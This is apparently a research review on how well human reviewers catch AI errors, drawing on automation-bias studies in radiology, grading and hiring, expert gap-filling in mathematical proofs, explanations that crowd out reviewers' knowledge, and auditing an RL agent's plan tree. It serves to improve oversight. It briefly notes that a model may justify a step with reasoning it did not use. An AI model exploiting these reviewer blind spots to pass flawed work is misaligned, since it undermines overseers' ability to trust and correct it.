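Kim and colleagues suggest using software to detect contradictions and then highlighting them. Unlike the tags in Highlighted Chain of Thought, these highlights would draw attention to reasons for rejecting an answer. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) describes a method that could produce them. In one example, a summary says that a law covers employers with "twenty" or more employees, while the source text says "four to fifteen". The method is meant to mark the wrong number and link it to the passage that contradicts it, so a reviewer can compare the two.

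Some evidence suggests that marks of this kind help people. Kim and colleagues review several experiments that highlighted the uncertain parts of a model's answer or added expressions of doubt. Some of these signals helped people rely on the model when it was right and not when it was wrong, but others did not. The hint pixels in Breakout also helped, because the map led people to a feature that the agent should not have been using.

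The effect of highlights depends on their quality. Jorge Ramírez and colleagues found in 2019 that good highlights saved people time and effort when they sorted texts into categories, while poor ones lowered their accuracy. Vicki Silvers Gier and colleagues found in 2009 that badly chosen highlights harmed reading comprehension.

In *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a test of how well software locates unsupported statements, a prompted language model at least partly marked 74.9% of the 10,066 passages that people had labelled as faulty. *SHAM-Bench* attributes 64% of the complete misses to mistakes in the human labels, so the model's true recall is probably higher. However, many marks had the wrong boundaries. Those that were too long included 23 extra words on average, and those that were too short left out 31.

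Reviewers would also need to know the marks' precision, because they would learn to ignore marks that often fall on sound text. High precision is also risky, because reviewers who find the marks reliable may start to treat unmarked text as already checked. An experiment on such marks should therefore count separately how many marked and unmarked faults people catch, and include some answers whose only fault is a missing step.

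## Whether experience protects reviewers from machine errors

The students who accepted more wrong answers when they saw highlights had no special knowledge of what they were checking. Radiologists and teachers have such knowledge, and researchers have given many of them machine output with planted errors. In these studies, expertise can mean years of practice, skill at the exact task, or knowledge of how the AI tends to fail. A reviewer can have one of these without the others. For example, a radiologist with twenty years of practice may be mediocre at spotting small lung nodules and know nothing about the software that marks them.

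### Lesions the software did not mark

The worry about computer-aided detection, the software that draws boxes on X-rays, is that readers stop looking for whatever it has missed.

Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, tested three radiologists on 180 chest X-rays, of which 120 showed a single nodule or mass. On 96 of those, a box correctly marked the lesion. Twelve had no box, and twelve had a box only in the wrong place. Twelve of the 60 healthy images had a false box. The researchers told the radiologists that the software had a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, meaning that it handled four in five diseased images and four in five healthy ones correctly. The radiologists read every image with the boxes and then, at least two weeks later, without them.

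The counts below follow from the paper's percentages. Here d′ measures how well each reader told diseased images from healthy ones.

| | Marked lesions found, of 96 (without boxes → with) | Unmarked lesions found, of 24 (without → with) | d′ (without → with) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 67 → 80 | 14 → 17 | 2.1 → 1.6 |
| Radiologist 2 | 79 → 95 | 16 → 2 | 1.2 → 1.8 |
| Radiologist 3 | 61 → 82 | 11 → 13 | 2.1 → 1.9 |

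Radiologist 2 almost stopped finding unmarked lesions when boxes were on the screen. The overall score doesn't show this, because the reader found 95 of the 120 lesions without boxes and 97 with them, and d′ also rose. Radiologist 2 went along with the display on 94.6% of the images, and anyone who copies software with 80% sensitivity and specificity gets the software's d′, about 1.7. A hospital that looked only at totals would conclude that the boxes had helped this reader, although they had mostly replaced the reader's judgement.

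With boxes, the other two radiologists found slightly more unmarked lesions but also raised more false alarms on healthy images. The drops in their d′ could be due to chance.

The three radiologists had 11, 5 and 1 years of experience. If the paper numbers them in that order, Radiologist 2, who stopped finding unmarked lesions, had five years of experience, and the reader with one year kept finding them. Three people are too few to establish a trend, but they show how much individuals can differ. Radiologist 2 was also the fastest, taking about 5 seconds over a typical image with a marked lesion, while the others took 13 to 15 seconds.

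AI marks do not always narrow a reader's search. In Matsumoto and colleagues' eye-tracking data, when a box correctly marked a lesion, readers looked at the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner and for longer, but they also looked at more of the lungs, by about 10 percentage points. Nor is a narrower search always worse. In a mammography study by Gommers and colleagues, which Matsumoto and colleagues summarise, readers with AI support looked at less of the breast and were more accurate. However, Matsumoto and colleagues analysed gaze only for correctly marked lesions, so their results do not show where readers looked when the software had missed something.

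Marks can also change how readily radiologists call women back without improving their ability to tell who has cancer. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, from 2003, radiologists reread old screening mammograms, some from women who had developed cancer before their next screening. Marks raised the share of women the radiologists would have called back from 22.3% to 30.7% among those whose cancers had the faintest signs, and from 16.9% to 23.9% among healthy women. These figures give a d′, a measure of how well the radiologists told the two groups apart, of about 0.2 both with and without marks. The software had marked something on roughly 82% of the healthy women's mammograms, so a mark carried little information.

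The timing of the marks may matter as much as their quality. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) compared showing marks together with the image and showing them only after people had searched it themselves. Searching first reduced the number of missed cancers without adding false alarms. When people could choose whether to call up the marks, few did. Cancer is rare in screening, and people are especially likely to miss rare things. *The message matters* (2024) cites estimates that initial screening misses 20 to 40% of breast cancers. Someone overseeing an agent that is usually right has a similar problem, so it may be worth controlling the order in which they see the evidence and the marks too.

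### Wrong suggestions and years of practice

The best-known comparison of readers with different levels of experience is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In the study, 27 radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into BI-RADS categories, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. A supposed AI suggested a category for each. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

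| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. Their advantage was not simply a habit of rejecting advice, since they did about as well as the others when the suggestion was correct. Nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, so each group's drop in accuracy between correct and wrong suggestions combines the help from the former with the harm from the latter. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions against applying the figures directly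 to practice because the AI was simulated.

A smaller study of brain scans found a similar pattern. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 scans with and without AI marks, some of which pointed to aneurysms that did not exist. Inexperienced readers rated the scans with false marks as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only 7 of 30 with them. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14. For very experienced readers, it was 19 with or without the marks.

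A much larger study found no advantage from experience, though it measured how much radiologists benefited from AI assistance rather than how well they resisted its errors. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed how 140 radiologists estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays, with and without an AI's estimates. They defined a radiologist's gain as how much the AI reduced their error, on a scale of 0 to 100. Years of experience did not predict the gain, and neither did specialising in chest imaging or having used AI tools before. Yu and colleagues also used all three characteristics together to predict which radiologists would gain more. Those predicted to gain more gained 0.07 points, and those predicted to gain less gained 0.09.

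A radiologist's performance without AI didn't predict the gain from AI either. When Yu and colleagues measured skill and gain on the same cases, weaker radiologists seemed to benefit most, but the relation was no longer significant when they used separate cases. Using the same cases can create this pattern because a radiologist who happens to misjudge a case will usually do better on another attempt at it, with or without help.

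These results are compatible with those of Dratsch and colleagues. In the chest X-ray data, the AI estimate was less than 20 points from the truth for 176,130 judgements and more than 80 points away for only 371. On those 371, the AI increased the radiologists' error by about 17 points. If experienced radiologists resisted such errors better, the advantage would hardly show in an average dominated by good estimates. Whether experience protects against the rare, large errors that an overseer is there to catch therefore remains open.

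Other comparisons by seniority have mixed results. The meta-analysis *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* (2026) found that junior clinicians using AI did worse than senior ones, but only after adjusting for the type of scan. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), qualified radiographers were more accurate than students whether the AI was right or wrong, but the overall difference was not statistically significant. Participants viewed the images on their own devices, which may have lowered everyone's accuracy.

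Experience can also make people too quick to overrule a machine. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked experienced tutors and people who had never tutored to judge, with help from an AI, whether a tutor's praise for a student was appropriate. The experienced tutors often overrode advice that was correct.

### Teachers and a grade anyone could check

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 teachers in Greece a task that required almost no skill. Each teacher saw a student's five answers, already labelled correct or incorrect, and a grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and others saw one, which deserved a 2. The researchers told each teacher that either a colleague or an AI had given the grade, then asked what grade the work should get.

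When the 5 was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from an AI corrected it less than teachers who thought it came from a colleague. Their own grades were on average 1.58 points from the fair one, compared with 1.38 for the other group, a difference of 14%. Goulas and colleagues report a difference of 22% after adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and background. When the 5 was too generous, there was no detectable difference between the two groups.

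The effect of the label did not vary significantly with teaching experience, which averaged about 20 years. *AI blind spot*, Monash Business School's account of the study, stresses that teachers who were younger, more highly educated and more confident with technology were the most likely to defer. The paper is more cautious because the margins of error for some of these groups overlap.

Since any teacher could work out the fair grade by counting the correct answers, the AI label probably affected teachers' willingness to overrule the grade more than their ability to see that it was wrong. But the label accounts for only a small part of the failure, because teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh grade also left much of the three-point error in place. Real grading is harder and done under time pressure, so the effect there could be quite different in size.

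### Highlights that accompany the advice

The suggestions in these experiments came with little or no explanation. In principle, an explanation could help an experienced reviewer by exposing a bad reason behind a suggestion. Several studies with clinicians have tested whether it does.

A 2022 experiment compared two kinds of explanation with 220 physicians in the United States, 132 of them radiologists. Each physician read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI that was wrong about two of them. Some saw boxes around the areas that supposedly led to the advice, while others saw a typical X-ray of the diagnosis the AI suggested.

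| | Correct diagnoses when the advice was right | Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Typical example | 85.3% | 26.1% |

Boxes helped physicians more than the other type of explanation did when the AI's advice was right. When the advice was wrong, both groups did badly, and the small difference between them could be due to chance. Physicians who saw boxes also moved towards the AI's answer faster, whether or not it was correct. Every group saw an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether boxes are better or worse than no explanation.

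Radiologists in the experiment seemed better than other physicians at sensing bad advice. On a scale from −4 to 4, they rated wrong advice 1.23 points less useful than right advice, while the other physicians' ratings differed by only 0.39 points. Most participants were still in training, so this advantage reflects knowledge of the specialty more than long practice.

A University of Michigan study came closer to the case where highlights should help most, because its highlights showed that the model was using the wrong evidence. According to The Hospitalist, clinicians read nine cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They were right 73% of the time on the two cases they judged without AI. Some of the models that advised them on later cases were systematically biased.

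According to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), a sound model with explanations raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. Biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, to about 62%, and explanations did not prevent the decline. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the highlights in these explanations marked irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians knew enough medicine to see that bone density was a poor reason for the diagnosis, but the highlights did not lead them to use that knowledge.

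People who saw saliency maps of the Breakout agent did better at spotting irrelevant evidence, but the researchers had asked them what the agent was using. The clinicians were diagnosing a patient and had not been asked to audit the model. The different tasks may explain much of the difference in results, though no experiment has tested this directly.

Explanations have had mixed results in medicine. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, another 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, then rose to 87.7% with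 an AI's prediction and 88.5% when a saliency map was added, though the last increase was not statistically significant.

These averages combine different kinds of error. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) reports interviews with radiologists who had used several explanations of an AI that judged how far a cancer had spread. One explanation let them check individual lesions, so they could catch an error in a particular place, but not evaluate how the system got from the lesions to a stage. A more abstract display exposed some faults in that logic, but the radiologists found it hard to interpret.

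### Skill at the exact task

Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, tested the same people on familiar and unfamiliar material. They showed 96 English speakers a program's classifications of handwritten digits. Half the digits were the ordinary ones participants had known since childhood, and half came from Kannada, an Indian script they did not know. For each script, participants first saw a typical, labelled version of every digit. They then rated whether the program had classified each image correctly, with three similar images from its training data shown as an explanation.

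| | Right classifications recognised | Wrong classifications recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar digits | almost 100% | 77% |
| Kannada digits | 90% | 43% |

If every error that people failed to recognise counts as a false acceptance, d′ was about 3.4 for the familiar digits and 1.1 for the Kannada ones, a large difference given that the same people used the same kind of explanation for both. Counting the errors this way makes the Kannada ones look slightly more convincing than they were, because their average rating was near the middle of the scale and many participants may have been unsure. Participants spent about 15 seconds on an error in either script, so they did not make up for their lack of knowledge by looking longer.

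Ford and Keane attribute the advantage to knowing how much a digit can vary before it becomes a different one. Someone who knows the digits can accept a 2 with a loop in its tail, but a newcomer can't tell whether the loop matters. Radiologists presumably learn the same kind of boundary between a harmless shadow and a nodule, and chess players learn such boundaries best in the openings they play.

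The experiment doesn't show whether the explanations helped, because everyone in it saw them. In an earlier study of familiar digits by the same research group, people who saw similar explanatory images rated the program's errors as less wrong than people who saw none did. Knowing the material well therefore did not fully protect them from a persuasive explanation.

Yu and colleagues' results also support the importance of task skill. Radiologists who were more accurate without AI did not gain more from using it, but their final judgements, which matter most to an organisation, were generally still more accurate. Of the three meanings of expertise, skill at the exact task has the strongest support. Years of practice helped against wrong suggestions in two small studies of radiologists, perhaps because practice on such images had built that skill, but made no clear difference to the teachers.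 An organisation choosing reviewers would therefore learn more from testing candidates on cases with known errors than from reading their CVs. The test would need to score marked and unmarked faults separately, or it could pass someone like Radiologist 2.

### Knowing how the machine fails

Much less research has tested whether knowing an AI's particular faults protects reviewers from its errors. Most of the evidence concerns weaker substitutes, such as knowing a general error rate or having used similar tools.

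The three chest radiologists knew the software's error rates, but one of them still followed it almost always. A radiologist who knows the error rate knows how often to expect a mistake but not which images are likely to contain one. The radiologists in Yu and colleagues' study received training on the system and saw examples of its predictions before they began, but its large errors still misled them.

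A short run of examples can even mislead reviewers. Dratsch and colleagues' participants saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, so their early experience gave them no reason for doubt. Ford and Keane describe an experiment by Nourani, King and Ragan in which people who knew the subject trusted a system more when its correct answers came first than when its errors did. People who didn't know the subject overestimated its accuracy in either order. This suggests that experts can learn from the mistakes they see an AI make.

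Reviewers also need to know how an AI's judgement relates to their own. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had seen themselves. But a radiologist and an AI often respond to the same features of the same image, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent tests. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to give a case to a human alone or to the AI alone, rather than to a human with AI assistance.

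Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers behind the grading experiment, argues in Monash Business School's account that telling people AI can be wrong is not enough, and that they need to see specifically how and when their own judgement is likely to be wrong. Her team is developing a training programme for teachers based on this idea, but the grading experiment did not test such training.

Such training could make reviewers too distrustful. A senior radiologist consulted for *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, a 2023 pilot study, said many colleagues had had bad experiences with older detection software and might now be prejudiced against AI. General distrust would only make reviewers stricter. To improve d′, training would have to teach reviewers which cases the AI tends to get wrong.

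## How reviewers fill gaps in an argument from their own knowledge

Almost every written argument leaves out steps, and a reviewer who knows the subject can often fill them in without effort. Mathematical proof is the best-studied case, because mathematicians check one another's reasoning as part of their job. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin called the reason that justifies a step in an argument a "warrant". Proofs leave many warrants unstated, since a proof that stated them all would be impractically long.

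### One missing warrant and three readers

In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock (2012) showed mathematicians several proofs, one of which has such a gap. The theorem is that if n² is divisible by 3, then so is n. The proof writes n² as 3x, rewrites that as n × n = 3x, and concludes without explanation that 3 divides n.

Suppose three people review the proof. Ana knows that 3 is prime, and that a prime that divides a product must divide at least one of the numbers multiplied. Since n² is n times n, she accepts the proof. Ben believes that any number that divides n² also divides n, so he accepts it too. His rule is false, because 4 divides 36, which is 6², but does not divide 6. Carla asks the author why the last line follows.

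Ana's warrant is true and completes the proof. But the text never mentions primes, so someone who shares Ben's belief could have written it. If you change every 3 to a 4, each line reads as convincingly as before, but the theorem is false. Ana has confirmed that a good proof exists, but she may have credited the author with a proof she completed herself.

The mistake would matter if the author were an AI agent that used Ben's rule again. For divisors from 2 to 12, the rule is right for seven (2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 10 and 11) and wrong for four (4, 8, 9 and 12). Ana would have no reason to expect an error with 4. Carla might also be misled, since a model can reply with the textbook warrant even if it didn't rely on that warrant. She would learn more by asking the agent to apply the same argument to 4.

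### Twelve mathematicians and eighteen students

Inglis and Alcock asked 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year students at Loughborough University to judge six short proofs, with no time limit, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The first four all concern the theorem about 3.

| Proof | Main weakness | Mathematicians who accepted it (of 12) | Students who accepted it (of 18) |
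|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calls a number divisible by 3 after showing that it leaves a remainder of 1 | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | Clumsy presentation | 7 | 11 |
| 3 | Never uses the fact that 3 is prime | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | Assumes what it should prove | 0 | 11 |
| 5 | Leaves definitions and assumptions unstated | 6 | 11 |
| 6 | Relies on a false statement | 0 | 8 |

Proofs 1, 4 and 6 contain clear mistakes. The mathematicians accepted none of them in 36 judgements, while the students accepted them in 28 of 54. If Proof 2 counts as the one sound proof, d′ is about 2.4 for the mathematicians and 0.2 for the students. These figures are rough because they depend on a single sound proof, which five mathematicians rejected, but the experts' advantage on clear mistakes is large. The mathematicians surely knew that the theorem about 3 is true but still rejected bad proofs of it.

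Proofs 3 and 4 both need the fact that 3 is prime, but neither states it. Proof 4 goes straight from "n² is a multiple of 3" to "n = 3m", which is a fair step if the author had that fact in mind. It then draws a conclusion about m that does not follow. Five mathematicians accepted Proof 3 and none accepted Proof 4. Perhaps they were willing to fill in a missing justification for an author who seemed competent, but not for one whose other lines suggested confusion. The study did not test this explanation. If it is right, reviewers will give an agent that writes fluently the benefit of the doubt more often than they should.

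### Reading back and forth between lines

Both groups took about the same time overall, but students spent 55% of their reading time on formulae and mathematicians 45%. Mathematicians also moved their eyes from one line to another about 79 times per proof, compared with 53 for students, and most of the extra movements were between neighbouring lines.

Inglis and Alcock suspected that the mathematicians were looking for warrants, and tested this with Proof 6. They classified six of its eight transitions between lines as needing a warrant and two as not needing one, such as a line that only defines a new number. Then they counted how often each reader went from a line back to the one before and forward again. Mathematicians did this 14.9 more times for the transitions that need a warrant than for the others, and students 5.0 more times. The result fits their suspicion, but only just reaches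 statistical significance. Because most of the transitions need a warrant, someone who reread everything more often would also show part of this difference.

A reader who looks for a warrant can also discover that there isn't one. Proof 6 includes the claim that every number leaving a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that does the same. A reader who tries to justify this will probably test some numbers and soon reach 9, which leaves a remainder of 1 but whose only prime factor, 3, leaves a remainder of 3. All 12 mathematicians rejected the proof. A reviewer who never tried to fill gaps would miss faults like this one, so it would be bad advice to tell experts to stop filling them.

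Whether a reader wrongly accepts a proof with a gap depends on how they fill it. Keith Weber and Lara Alcock divided checking a step into three parts: noticing that it needs a warrant, working out which warrant the author intended, and judging whether that warrant holds. In a 2008 study, Weber watched eight mathematicians check proofs. They sometimes skipped the second part and satisfied themselves that a step was true by trying a few examples or making an informal argument that was clearly not the author's. Inglis and Alcock note that this presumably works only for a reader who already believes the step. A reader can reject a proof for a bad warrant only if they know which warrant the author intended.

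An overseer who fills gaps in an agent's explanation without working out what the agent intended may approve the agent's method after checking a different one. Ignoring the author's intention does little harm when a mathematician wants to know whether a theorem is true.

### What experts let an author leave out

In two studies, mathematicians disagreed about whether some proofs were valid, although some philosophers and education researchers had assumed that mathematicians almost always agree. Weber's eight mathematicians were unanimous on only two of the four proofs about divisibility by 3, and one or two dissented on each of the others. In the Loughborough study, the mathematicians split almost evenly on three of the six proofs.

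The mathematicians split six to six on Proof 5, which derives a standard result in calculus, the integral of 1/x, by taking a limit. One step is justified only by "properties of e". One mathematician thought the proof was probably valid but complained of "a lot of assumptions sort of hidden under the hood". Another expected the argument to work but could not tell which definitions the author had started from. Both had seen the gap and were deciding whether the author was entitled to leave it.

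The earlier study had only 12 participants, and some of their disagreement could have come from overlooking an error. In *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs* (2013), Inglis, Weber, Alcock and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos showed a calculus argument to a much larger group and again found substantial disagreement. Applied mathematicians accepted the argument more often than pure mathematicians did. Most people who had accepted it did not change their minds after reading an objection that others had raised. If they had just missed the problem, more of them should have changed their verdict.

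Two reviewers may therefore read an agent's reasoning equally carefully and still disagree about whether it passes. An organisation could reduce these disagreements by deciding in advance which steps an agent must state. Inglis and Alcock make a similar suggestion for teaching: state more of the warrants, so that readers only have to judge them. They also see drawbacks, because readers who never have to work anything out may pay less attention, and detail that helps a beginner can distract an expert.

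### Whether experts skim before they check

Several of the mathematicians Weber interviewed said they first skim a proof to see its structure and then read it line by line. In a later survey, 92% of mathematicians agreed that they often do this with proofs in respected journals.

Eye tracking has not confirmed that mathematicians scan a proof before reading it closely. In the six-proof study, mathematicians first looked at a proof's last line about halfway through their reading time on average, and students about two thirds of the way through. One mathematician said afterwards that she usually scans a proof first, but her eye movements did not match that description.

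Weber and Mejía-Ramos objected that averages hide differences between readers. By their analysis, half of the mathematicians had read through Proof 5 within 30% of their total time. Inglis and Alcock replied in *Skimming* that a single apparent early glance at the last line may be only a blink or a head movement. One mathematician's eyes landed there after 0.6% of the reading time and did not return until 51%. Inglis and Alcock argued that nobody had finished a first pass in much less than 30% of the time, which is slow for a skim.

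Weber and Mejía-Ramos also thought the proofs were too short to reveal how experts normally read. Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics*, therefore recorded ten mathematicians reading research papers of 4 to 53 pages from their own fields. They counted a reader as skimming if attention reached the last third of the paper during the first third of the reading time, and no reader met this criterion. But these mathematicians were reading to summarise a paper, not to check it, and had to page through it in order on a screen. Inglis and Alcock also allow that mathematicians may use "skim" to describe much slower reading, perhaps even the entire recorded sessions, which lasted up to an hour.

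The dispute is not settled, but it is a reason to be careful with experts' accounts of how they read. If a designer asks senior reviewers how they check a trace and builds the screen around their answers, the screen may support a way of checking that the reviewers don't actually use.

### Remembering what was not there

The mathematicians who complained about Proof 5 knew that something was missing. But a reader may fill a gap without noticing it, as a chess player can put a bishop on its usual square without having looked there.

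Memory experiments have found similar errors in other fields. Alan Castel and colleagues (2007), in *The Dark Side of Expertise*, had people study a list of animals whose names are also the names of American football teams. Those who knew a lot about football recalled more of the list than those who knew little, but they were also more likely to recall team animals that had not been on it. Baird (2003), in *Experts Sometimes Show More False Recall Than Novices*, reported similar errors among investment experts who studied lists of investment terms. Template theory offers one explanation, since a missing item that usually belongs with the others would act like a default value in an empty slot, but these experiments do not show that people stored the lists as templates.

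Checking an argument is very different from recalling a list, and a reviewer can usually look back at the text, but nobody rereads all of a long trace at every step. For example, an engineer who has just read forty lines of an agent's plan for moving a database may remember a backup step that isn't there, because such plans normally begin with one. Searching the plan for "backup" would take seconds, but the engineer would first have to doubt the memory.

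### When shown reasoning displaces what the reviewer knows

In these examples, reviewers add their own knowledge to someone else's argument. People can also do the opposite when they read an AI's reasoning, and make less use of something they know that the AI does not.

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested this with 752 people playing hiring managers. Each candidate had scores for education, experience and personality fit, and a formula that gave most weight to fit determined who should be hired. The AI never saw the fit score. Participants didn't see it for the first 20 candidates, but they did for the next 20, and they knew that the AI could not. For each candidate, they decided on their own, saw the AI's recommendation, and then decided again. They earned money for correct answers. One group saw none of the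 AI's reasoning, another saw a brief version, and another saw a longer one.

| Reasoning shown | Agreed with the AI, without the fit score | Agreed with the AI, with the fit score | Gain in accuracy from the fit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

Participants in every group used their extra information, but those who saw the AI's reasoning gained less from it. Longer reasoning was no more persuasive than the brief version. The loss occurred even though participants had the usual remedies: they had already committed to an answer and knew exactly what the AI lacked.

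The loss was only two or three percentage points, and displacement may not explain all of it. Seeing the reasoning made people slightly more accurate with the first 20 candidates, when following the AI was a good strategy, so they had less to gain afterwards. The participants were not experts, and their private knowledge was a number on the screen. Chen and colleagues point out that real experts might trust their own knowledge more, or find reasoning in their field's jargon especially convincing.

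*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 people screened 48 proposals submitted to MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social projects. According to the D^3 Institute at Harvard, 72 of the screeners were experts and 156 were not. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation to pass or reject, and others saw the recommendation with a written rationale. Across 3,002 decisions, screeners with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendation, especially when it was to reject. The rationales increased compliance without improving the quality of the decisions.

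In the 2025 account, both groups with AI did better than people working alone. A 2026 version is less favourable to explanations. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that recommendations improved decisions when given alone but not when given with a rationale. Screeners who read a rationale were more likely to follow mistaken advice to reject a proposal. This report counts that as a false acceptance of the AI's output, even though the screener rejected the proposal. The researchers attribute these errors to people "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

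*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, the technology company Okoone's summary of the 2026 version, reports that overall agreement with the AI was roughly 75% with or without a rationale. If that is right, an organisation that tracked only the agreement rate would have missed the effect on rejections. According to the summary, "mistaken" meant contrary to the judgement of four experts. Early proposals have no agreed right answer, and experts can disagree about a proposal for a health project, since they can disagree even about a five-line proof.

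Other studies of written explanations found weaker effects. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely on the AI somewhat more but did not substantially change their accuracy. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye tracking and found that people looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were supposed to judge, but accepted no more of the AI's advice than people who saw none. Looking less at the evidence therefore does not always change the decision, at least when the advice is as good as it appears.

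Explanations can also help people use what they know. In an experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), explanations that complemented people's private information made their decisions more accurate, although people undervalued the explanations. The trade publication Digital Health Insights describes a study in which written explanations did not make physicians significantly more accurate, but did make their confidence a better indicator of whether they were right. A physician who is unsure for good reason can ask for another test or a second opinion, but a study that scores only the diagnosis would not record that.

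### Proofs that a computer can check

A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules of logic. In 2026, AI systems produced machine-checkable proofs for problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Readers of such a proof don't have to supply missing steps or guess what the author meant.

In Lean, a widely used proof checker, an author can finish proving the theorem about 3 by citing a general result about primes, but must also prove that 3 is prime. Lean therefore requires the author to supply the warrant that Ana supplied for herself. The same argument would fail for 4, which cannot be proved prime.

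People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant. Proof 6 was supposed to show that there are infinitely many primes of the form 4k + 1, such as 5, 13 and 17. Someone might translate "p has the form 4k + 1" into Lean as "(p − 1) ÷ 4 equals some whole number k". That works in ordinary arithmetic, where 13 qualifies because 12 ÷ 4 is 3, and 7 does not because 6 ÷ 4 is 1.5. But Lean rounds down when it divides one natural number by another, so 6 ÷ 4 is 1 and 7 qualifies, as does every other prime. The formal theorem is then only that there are infinitely many primes, which Euclid already proved.

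Lean would accept a correct proof of that statement. A mathematician who read the statement quickly might take the division sign in its usual sense and see the theorem they expected, filling a gap in the statement instead of the steps. Gap filling in a statement is easier to guard against, because a statement is usually far shorter than its proof and a reviewer can test it on cases with known answers. Trying 7 would expose the error here. When a statement depends on newly written definitions, though, the reviewer has to check those as well.

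Proof checkers work only on goals that someone has stated formally, and few of the tasks people give to agents are stated that way. For example, a request to compare how fast two groups of fruit flies move does not specify which way of averaging is correct, so someone who knows the field still has to judge the method.

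## Finding faults in an agent's plan or record of steps

A strategy game has fixed rules, so a reviewer can show that a step in an agent's reasoning is wrong even when nobody knows the best move. Researchers at Oregon State University used such a game to test whether people can find faults in an agent's plan. Their agent plays Tug of War, a two-player game that runs on the StarCraft 2 engine, and lays out each plan as a tree of possible moves and predicted positions.

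### A plan in the form of a tree

The game has two lanes, each with one player's base at one end and the opponent's at the other. Every 30 seconds, the players spend money on buildings that produce troops, which march down the lane and fight automatically. A player wins by destroying one of the opponent's bases. If every base survives 40 rounds, the player with the weakest base loses.

*Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (Lam, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes how the agent decides what to buy. The agent picks out 20 promising purchases for itself and 10 replies for the opponent, then predicts the position 30 seconds later for each of the 200 combinations. It repeats the process from each of those positions with five purchases and three replies, which gives up to 3,000 positions one minute ahead. It estimates its chance of winning from each of these.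 It then works backwards, assuming the opponent always picks the most damaging reply, and chooses the purchase with the best result. The reviewer sees the purchases, predicted positions and win chances, and can open or close branches.

This tree is the calculation that produced the decision, unlike a language model's written reasoning. The agent learned its predictions from practice games, but the procedure that combines them is sound, so a bad decision must come from a bad prediction. A reviewer can therefore check predictions one at a time without following the whole calculation, even if the agent is the better player.

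Five of the agent's developers and designers tried this for about four hours. They chose games the agent had lost and focused on moments just before its estimated chance of winning fell sharply. Several of its predictions broke the game's rules. In one, a base was almost destroyed in round 39 but healthier in round 40, although bases cannot recover health. In another, the opponent had two immortals, the most expensive kind of troop, without a building that could produce them. The agent also predicted that it would lose one of its bases, which would end the game, but then planned another round with some chance of winning.

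Each position in the base-health example could occur in a real game. The fault is in the step from one to the other, so marking the base in a single position would not reveal it. The developers knew to compare the two positions because they had designed the game.

### Reviewing one decision at a time

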